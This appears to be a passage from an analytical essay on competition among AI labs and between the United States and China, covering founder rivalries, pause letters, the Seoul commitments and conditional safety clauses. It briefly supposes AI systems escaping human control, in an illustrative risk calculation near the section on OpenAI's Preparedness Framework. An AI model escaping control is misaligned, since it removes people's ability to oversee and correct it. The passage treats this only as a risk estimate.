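At the start, the founders shared a fear that Hassabis would end up with too much power and a belief that they would use such power better. This wasn't group loyalty, because they had no group to be loyal to until they created one. They soon had the same fear about one another. In September 2017, while the four were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They wrote that if the founders were worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis, they should not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. They also admitted that the prospect of making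 money had influenced their own decisions.

Rivalry also changed what the founders thought about openness. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AGI came closer, though sharing everything helped with hiring in the meantime. That December, according to Field, Musk wondered whether the non-profit form had been a mistake because it lacked urgency. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, agreed, and added that a small lab publishing openly might be helping Google, which could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. Musk left the board in February.

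### Promises without penalties

The same people were also promising restraint. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Musk and Hassabis signed it, along with thousands of AI and robotics researchers. The signers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and warned that autonomous weapons could become cheap enough for anyone to buy. Governments discussed a ban at the United Nations, where decisions required consensus, but had not agreed on one by the end of 2022.

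In January 2017 the institute brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, where biologists had written their rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The resulting Asilomar AI Principles include a race-avoidance clause, under which teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis, Musk, Altman and Sutskever all endorsed the principles. But nobody defined the safety standards, and the clause included no call to slow down, so Musk wasn't breaking it when he demanded more urgency a year later. By 2017 the AI labs were also funding themselves or finding their own investors, unlike the biologists of 1975, who had depended on funders who could withhold grants.

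In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The Charter set out terms that a lab should accept if it is racing only because it trusts itself to be careful. In the terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a certain kind of rival.

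But OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful enough and how close they were. The clause also offered little help in a close race. If two labs each had an even chance of building AGI within two years, each could say that the other was not ahead. And the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the company had to keep racing until the clause took effect.

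In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay its first investors up to a hundred times what they had put in. In the announcement, OpenAI repeated its promise to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors got less or nothing as a result. OpenAI never invoked the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had left it out of a new set of principles.

### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

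Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) says he left to build a more trusted model. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* quotes him as saying the decision was about trust and shared values among the founders. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes the split partly to doctrine, reporting that Amodei took seriously the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation and thought Altman and the other executives didn't take it seriously enough.

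A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima adds personal reasons for Amodei's departure. Amodei was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt Altman played down his contribution. He fought to keep Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's language models. By 2020 the executives were writing hostile reviews of one another. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said he would report only to the board and could not work with Brockman.

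National loyalty comes up once in the same account. In late 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help companies, and eventually governments, coordinate on advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. He had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. Sharing the technology among rivals might have reduced the fear of falling behind, but Amodei saw it as arming the other side.

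In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training Claude, a chatbot stronger than anything Amodei had seen. According to Perrigo, he held it back for further safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which is good evidence that Amodei was not motivated only by money in 2022. But it was a poor test of whether restraint can spread between labs, because OpenAI had not agreed to wait and had no reason to.

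Critics quoted by Perrigo argue that a safety-minded lab at the frontier still adds to the pressure on everyone else. The 2013 model gives a rough estimate of this effect. With two labs, full enmity, µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 50%. A third lab raises it to 67%, and enmity among all three would have to fall by a third to bring it back to 50%. The calculation is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the model assumes that all labs behave alike, while the founders argued that theirs would be more careful. But they also left after years of personal quarrels, so the split was unlikely to reduce enmity.

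### China's plan and the American reaction

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan called for the core AI industry to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030.

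In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to seize the initiative because, it said, the major developed countries were already treating AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security. The Obama White House had published its own AI strategy documents the previous autumn. Much of the Chinese plan concerns factories, hospitals, an ageing population and the control of society, which would be odd in a declaration of a race to superintelligence. The State Council also supported open-source sharing and international research, and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

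Some of the activity also followed fashion. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a boom in which every mid-sized Chinese technology company seemed to want to show off a self-driving car.

American readers mostly noticed the plan's 2030 date. Within a day of the plan's publication, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about it. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and set out a path for OpenAI to go from a non-profit to a for-profit company, and then to a government project. The founders had already been discussing a for-profit company for other reasons, but the Chinese threat made the idea easier to justify.

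That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which told Congress in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete. This looks like Jervis's security dilemma, with each government citing the other's plans as the reason for its own. One difference from the naval race before 1914 is that a fleet was visible and had an obvious use, whereas in 2017 nobody could say how much of China's AI spending would go into weapons and how much into reading medical scans.

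### Google and Project Maven

At Google, loyalty to country and loyalty to company came into open conflict. The company had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,100 employees signed a letter that began "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 eventually signed and a dozen resigned.

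The letter, reproduced in Stein (2018), demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Academic researchers supported the staff in their own letter, which also asked Google not to let the military use the personal data it had collected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, asked whether a global company with access to billions of people's lives should strengthen one country's military dominance. Google had users and engineers from all over the world, so the United States was not obviously the company's own side.

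Google gave way in June, when Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that it would not renew the contract. She reportedly said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had taken the work when it was pursuing military contracts more aggressively (ITPro, *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*). On 7 June Google published principles ruling out many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Kelleher (2018) was unimpressed in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and casilli.fr's *An open letter* (2018) points out that Google still intended to work with the military.

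Loyalty to country lost out, at least for the moment. Employees who objected on grounds of conscience got much of what they wanted, but largely because their protest threatened the company. The signers had cited both Google's moral responsibility and "the threat to Google's reputation", and the second is closer to the reason Greene reportedly gave. If managers had come to share the moral objection, they would probably have accepted the demand for a complete and permanent ban on warfare technology. Instead they gave up the contract and adopted principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons but left room for other military work. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although internal emails suggested that it might grow much larger. Loyalty to the company probably motivated people on both sides, since employees who wanted to stay proud of Google had a reason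 to sign.

The protest worked because the employees had something to withhold. Good AI engineers were scarce, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook were all bidding for them. Journal editors had a similar hold over physicists in 1940. But Google's staff had no power over the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. (Researchers across the field disagreed about defence work then, and still do.)

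Critics called Google disloyal for refusing to work with the Pentagon. In 2019 the investor Peter Thiel said it was "seemingly treasonous" for the company to do so while running an AI centre in Beijing. Until 2025, Google kept its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Researchers caught between the two countries

Individual scientists kept working together for longer than might be expected given the political rivalry. The organisers of a leading AI conference moved their 2017 meeting by a week because it clashed with Chinese New Year and many of the papers had Chinese authors. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in 2019. About 29% of the top researchers had earned their first degree in China, and more than half of those were working in the United States.

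Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted roughly four times as many joint US–Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, and more than for any other pair of countries. But the total rose by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the smallest annual increase of the period. These figures cannot isolate the effect of politics, because the pandemic could also explain the slowdown and papers appear a year or more after researchers begin to collaborate.

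Governments supplied most of the pressure. In 2018 the United States began limiting some Chinese graduate students in robotics and other advanced fields to one-year visas. The Justice Department opened its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed cases against academics and ended in 2022. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion", and officials had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September.

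A 2019 dispute shows that researchers opposed excluding colleagues from peer review because of national rivalry. After Washington restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes many AI papers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing submissions because its managers feared breaking the law. Chinese scientists protested, and some threatened to leave. Under this pressure, the society obtained a clarification from the US government and reversed its decision within days.

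### The chip controls of October 2022

The largest step came on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories to produce them. The rule covered chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips, because training a large model means running thousands of them together. Nvidia's leading chip could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, exactly the rule's threshold. The company soon offered Chinese customers a version limited to 400, and the United States extended the rule to cover that version a year later.

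China's State Council had admitted in 2017 that high-end chips were one of the country's weaknesses. American officials justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons programmes and the surveillance of citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

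The goal Sullivan described is comparative. A government that cared only about its own progress would gain nothing from slowing a rival's, and would lose the sales. In the earlier assurance game, this goal corresponds to a positive w, meaning that a rival's gain counts as a loss. A government could want the lead only because it feared China's army, without any loyalty or ill will. Earlier American restrictions had mostly targeted particular Chinese organisations, such as Huawei, but the new ones applied to the whole country. China's government accused the United States of protecting its technological hegemony and complained to the World Trade Organization. The restrictions also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a patriotic cause.

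### Did talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not anyone was really racing. Thilo Hagendorff argues in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that such language also makes precautions look like impediments, and that people can turn the race into cooperation only if they stop thinking in in-groups and out-groups. Kerry McInerney adds in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American rhetoric revives an old racial fear of Asia and presents the competition as a clash of civilisations. If she is right, the damage could be considerable, because people in experiments were most willing to harm another group when the division between the groups was moral.

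Critics also ask who benefits from talk of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents American politicians using it to argue for lighter regulation at home, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has used it to argue against copyright rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh now goes further than he did in 2018, writing that the idea that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

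The main reply, which Hagendorff concedes, is that a race had long been under way in practice. China's State Council wrote in 2017 of seizing the strategic initiative in international competition over AI, so the idea was not purely American. The American concern was not just a performance for voters, either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found Biden's senior officials blunter in private than in public, judging every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting ahead.

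Biden's officials, however, could have sincerely believed that China was racing to build superintelligence and still been wrong, just as Joliot's group sincerely believed in competitors who did not exist. The 2017 plan shows that China was competing for industries, prestige and military strength, but not that it was racing to build superintelligence. The chip controls then gave China a reason to catch up, whether or not it had been in such a race.

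Ó hÉigeartaigh also says, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. The OpenAI emails support him for the early years. Musk and his colleagues bring up Google and DeepMind year after year but mention China only briefly, in July 2017, when they were already looking for reasons to change course.

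## Pledges under pressure, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT's success gave every frontier lab a reason to hurry. Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners asked the labs to stop, governments issued joint warnings, and the labs wrote safety rules for themselves. Most of the promises were easy to make. Problems arose when keeping one would have given an advantage to another company or to China.

### The six-month pause letter

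On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The letter lists 31,810 signatures. The Decoder names Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and three DeepMind researchers among the signers. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

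No leading lab paused. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk had registered a new AI company the month the letter came out, and he launched it that summer as xAI. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signers wanted, but because it had made no commitment, its rivals had no reason to wait as well.

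The signers quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of their computing power, and replied, "That point is now." So the two sides disagreed about timing more than about principle. But the terms favoured labs with weaker models, which could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 while OpenAI could not have moved past it. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, made the same objection about countries, saying a pause would simply benefit China.

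Biologists kept to a moratorium in 1974 and 1975 that was about as long as the AI pause proposed in 2023. The scientists who proposed the moratorium were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signers of the 2023 proposal were asking other people to stop. None of the labs agreed to the 2023 pause, so none broke a pledge by continuing their work.

### The OpenAI board and the staff letter

OpenAI had one internal check on its leaders. The directors of its non-profit parent could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 four of them dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that he had misled the board for years, including about the company's safety processes. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes her interview and a reply from Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board. Taylor said a law firm's review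 had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore tested whether anyone could overrule the head of a frontier lab, and tested restraint only indirectly.

By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

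The signers, nearly all of OpenAI's staff, threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. They wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. This looks like extraordinary loyalty, though it is hard to say to what. It seems to have been to Altman and to one another, and much less to the non-profit whose directors were supposed to protect that mission.

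Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without him. Toner accepts both explanations and adds a third. Some employees stood to make a lot of money, some loved their teams or feared for their jobs, and some were afraid that Altman would retaliate if he won. She says that people inside the company heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

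Employees also risked little by making the threat, because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who followed Altman and the head of Salesforce had offered to match OpenAI salaries. Their colleagues could see who signed. In the Southampton experiment, women who expected to face their teammates were much more likely to do what they thought those teammates wanted, so the 97% probably overstates how many people privately wanted Altman back. Employees could have signed out of friendship, concern for their shares or fear, and it is impossible to distinguish these motives from the number of signatures alone.

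Sutskever's case is no easier to interpret. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025 (The Star, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). But he confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic held merger talks in 2023. A merger would have been in the spirit of OpenAI's Charter, which promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that the idea had made him very unhappy and that he really did not want it. He had just voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive for dishonesty, so his reaction is slight evidence of attachment to the company itself rather than blind loyalty to its leaders, though he may have had unstated doubts about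 Anthropic.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments began making their own promises two weeks before the OpenAI crisis. On 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a world first. They recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm through misuse or loss of control. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that they also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce these dangers.

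No government promised to delay or give up anything. A forum post, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the wording "maybe B+" and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". The declaration still had some value because the American and Chinese governments had signed the same description of the danger, and rivals who both think disaster is likely face something closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

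The companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds and publish them before a third summit in Paris the following February. China's government sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

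These were the strongest pledges any frontier lab had yet made, and many of the companies produced the documents they required. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve published safety policies by March 2025, though none came from a Chinese company. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed a separate set of domestic commitments in December 2024. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had set up an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with the power to delay a release.

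The pledges' weak point was enforcement. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Neither the parliamentarians nor the other companies that had signed could penalise it. A company could also technically keep its promise without ever halting a model's development or release, if it set its risk thresholds high enough.

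### Promises that depend on rivals

The Seoul promise made no exception for a company whose competitors ignored it, but labs wrote such exceptions into their own policies. In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

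OpenAI's version, of April 2025, drew the most attention. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as a critic. The full rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are stricter than that line suggests. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the other release has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them. It also has to stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this.

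There is a good case for such a clause. If two models could each help an amateur make a biological weapon and one has no safeguards, an attacker will use that one. Strict safeguards on the other model then protect almost nobody, but they still annoy legitimate biologists, who may switch to the careless company. An exception that a lab admits to in advance is also more honest than an absolute promise that everyone expects it to break. The clause might even deter a reckless developer, who gains less from dropping safeguards if competitors will do the same.

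That argument works for misuse, where the attacker needs only one model, but not for loss of control, where every badly controlled system is a separate danger. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so a second careless lab nearly doubles the risk. OpenAI's clause covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as AI that speeds up AI research.

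Even when misuse is the only risk, a clause of this kind can undo a shared standard while every lab follows its rule of keeping stronger safeguards than its rivals. Suppose labs A, B and C each keep their safeguards at 90 on a made-up scale from 0 to 100, and each will drop to five points above its least careful rival. If a fourth lab, D, then releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 50, A, B and C will all drop to 55.

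| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D releases its model | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| A adjusts | 55 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| B and C adjust | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| D cuts again | 55 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| A, B and C adjust | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

D had been saving time and money by being 40 points laxer than the others. Their adjustment wiped out most of that advantage, so D cuts a second time. A, B and C never undercut D, but their level of care ends up tied to that of the least careful lab in the world, which may never have made any promise.

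OpenAI's best protection against this slide is the condition about overall risk, but each lab applies such a test only to the risk it adds. If D has already created a 10% risk of serious harm, and A, B and C each add one percentage point, each of the three can call its contribution small even though the total rises to 13%. The clause also lacks a rule for restoring the old safeguards if the other developer improves. In Plous's laboratory games, players who merely copied each other's last move kept the competition going, and OpenAI's clause allows copying only when the other developer weakens its safeguards.

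Whether a safety pledge holds under pressure depends largely on who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that is the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot block the decision. The board can reverse it, but the directors know that most of those who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats after he returned. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)), six months after Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitment to pause.

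### Google gives up its weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI weapons did not depend on what anyone else did. After the Project Maven protests of 2018, Google had ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted both promises. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) notes that a section on "responsible development and deployment" replaced them. Google now promises to consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, a judgement it can make differently each time.

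Google's reasons were national. In the company's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Seven years after the Maven protests, Google's executives were writing as if the company were on one side of that competition. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, but he did not openly contradict it because it covered only weapons beyond meaningful human control.

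Google also had commercial reasons. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, that December. Anthropic had agreed with Palantir to supply American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, compared with the roughly $9 million Google had given up over Maven. A patriotic reason for dropping the pledge is harder to believe because Google also stood to gain from it.

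Google's staff had also lost much of their power to object. In April 2024 the company fired about fifty people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reports that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, criticized the 2025 change, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed.

### The case for a democratic lead

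Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much fuller case for the national argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him from its research staff. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and whichever state controlled the result might gain a decisive military advantage. He feared that China would steal the technology because American labs guarded their secrets so badly. He cited physicists' 1940 decision to withhold Fermi's carbon measurements as a precedent for secrecy.

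Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large lead so that it would have time to be careful. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to solve a safety problem with its AI and still be first, but would lose a two-month lead by doing so. He also suggested offering China a share of the benefits once the American lead was secure.

The 2013 race model partly supports him. When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Halving enmity while leaving the lead at 0.2 has the same effect. But if measures that double the lead, such as chip controls, also raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Such measures improve safety only if they increase the lead proportionally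 more than they increase enmity.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries. The coalition could then use its military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. He defended chip controls again in January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised Americans with a cheap and capable model. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he objected to what an authoritarian government might do with their work.

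A person can hold this view without hostility towards the Chinese. Someone who believes that a dictatorship armed with superintelligence would never fall will consider a Chinese victory nearly as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 on the model's scale. But they should be willing to slow down if the danger of dictatorship went away, or if slowing down did not increase that danger. They should also worry about their own government, since the same technology would free any ruler from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

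The Trump administration took up the race without most of this reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Its more than ninety measures include cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, selling American AI to allies and enforcing the chip controls more strictly. They also include funding research on how to understand and control AI systems, and testing frontier models for security risks in government. The plan does not propose using part of the lead to slow down, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a large one.

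Chinese leaders meanwhile called for both self-reliance and cooperation. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must mobilise national resources to master advanced chips and basic software, and that AI brought unprecedented risks. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

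The two positions are more compatible than they may seem. A country that is behind and cut off from foreign chips has every reason both to make its own and to ask the leader to share. Neither shows that the offer was insincere. But mutual suspicion is enough to create the security dilemma Jervis described. An American official could read the self-reliance as racing and the cooperation as a trick, while a Chinese official who read the word "dominance" in a White House document would hardly feel reassured.

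### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, tests the national argument for deregulation by asking whether giving up safety rules makes a country safer. Abiri calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds it in Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and in OpenAI's advice to the White House a month later, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

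Abiri thinks the bargain rests on three false promises:

- **A lasting lead.** The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safeguards permanently gets an advantage that may be gone within a year.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri's example is the car industry, where he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD.
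- **Greater security.** Models without safeguards help propagandists and hackers now, could later help small groups to make biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control. A country is exposed to all of this even if it is winning.

The third point is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. A terrorist can turn a poorly protected American model against Americans. If China then relaxes its own rules to keep up, both countries face two sets of dangerous models and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

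The other two are less secure. Scores on public tests say little about military power, and if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months could matter more than it ever has. Aschenbrenner would add that the gap closes quickly because the labs are careless with their secrets, which is a reason to impose security rules on them. Environmental standards are also an imperfect comparison, since a month of safety testing delays a release by a month. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger against Vance than against Aschenbrenner, who wanted the government to take much closer control, or Amodei, who publicly opposed the ban on state laws.

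The word "mutually" is also a strong claim. President Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. China, however, has required companies since August 2023 to register public chatbots and submit them for a security assessment. Those rules are largely about political content, but they still slow companies down, and China kept them while American politicians were citing China as the reason to have fewer rules.

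### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has since drawn 134,015 signatories, according to the institute's website, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. They include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist and long one of the fiercest American critics of China's government.

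The new demand avoids two problems with the old one. Nobody has built the forbidden system, so a laggard can't use the time to catch up with a leader who has stopped. The ban also has no fixed end date at which the race would resume. In the models, rivalry does more damage to a pause after which somebody will eventually win the race than to a ban under which nobody wins, so two governments that detest each other could in principle both prefer the ban.

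The statement was also easier to sign because it would not have required any company to stop its current work. The signers did not specify where ordinary frontier AI ends and superintelligence begins, so a lab could keep working towards that line while insisting that it had not crossed it. None of the heads of the leading labs signed. The statement also included no way for the United States and China to check what was happening in each other's data centres.

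## Commitments dropped and a joint call to slow down, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own. By mid-September the heads of four rival labs had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Both positions, though seemingly opposed, rest on the belief that a lab achieves little by holding back alone.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did, except that from October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor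 went ahead without them.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

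In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in Washington.
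- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

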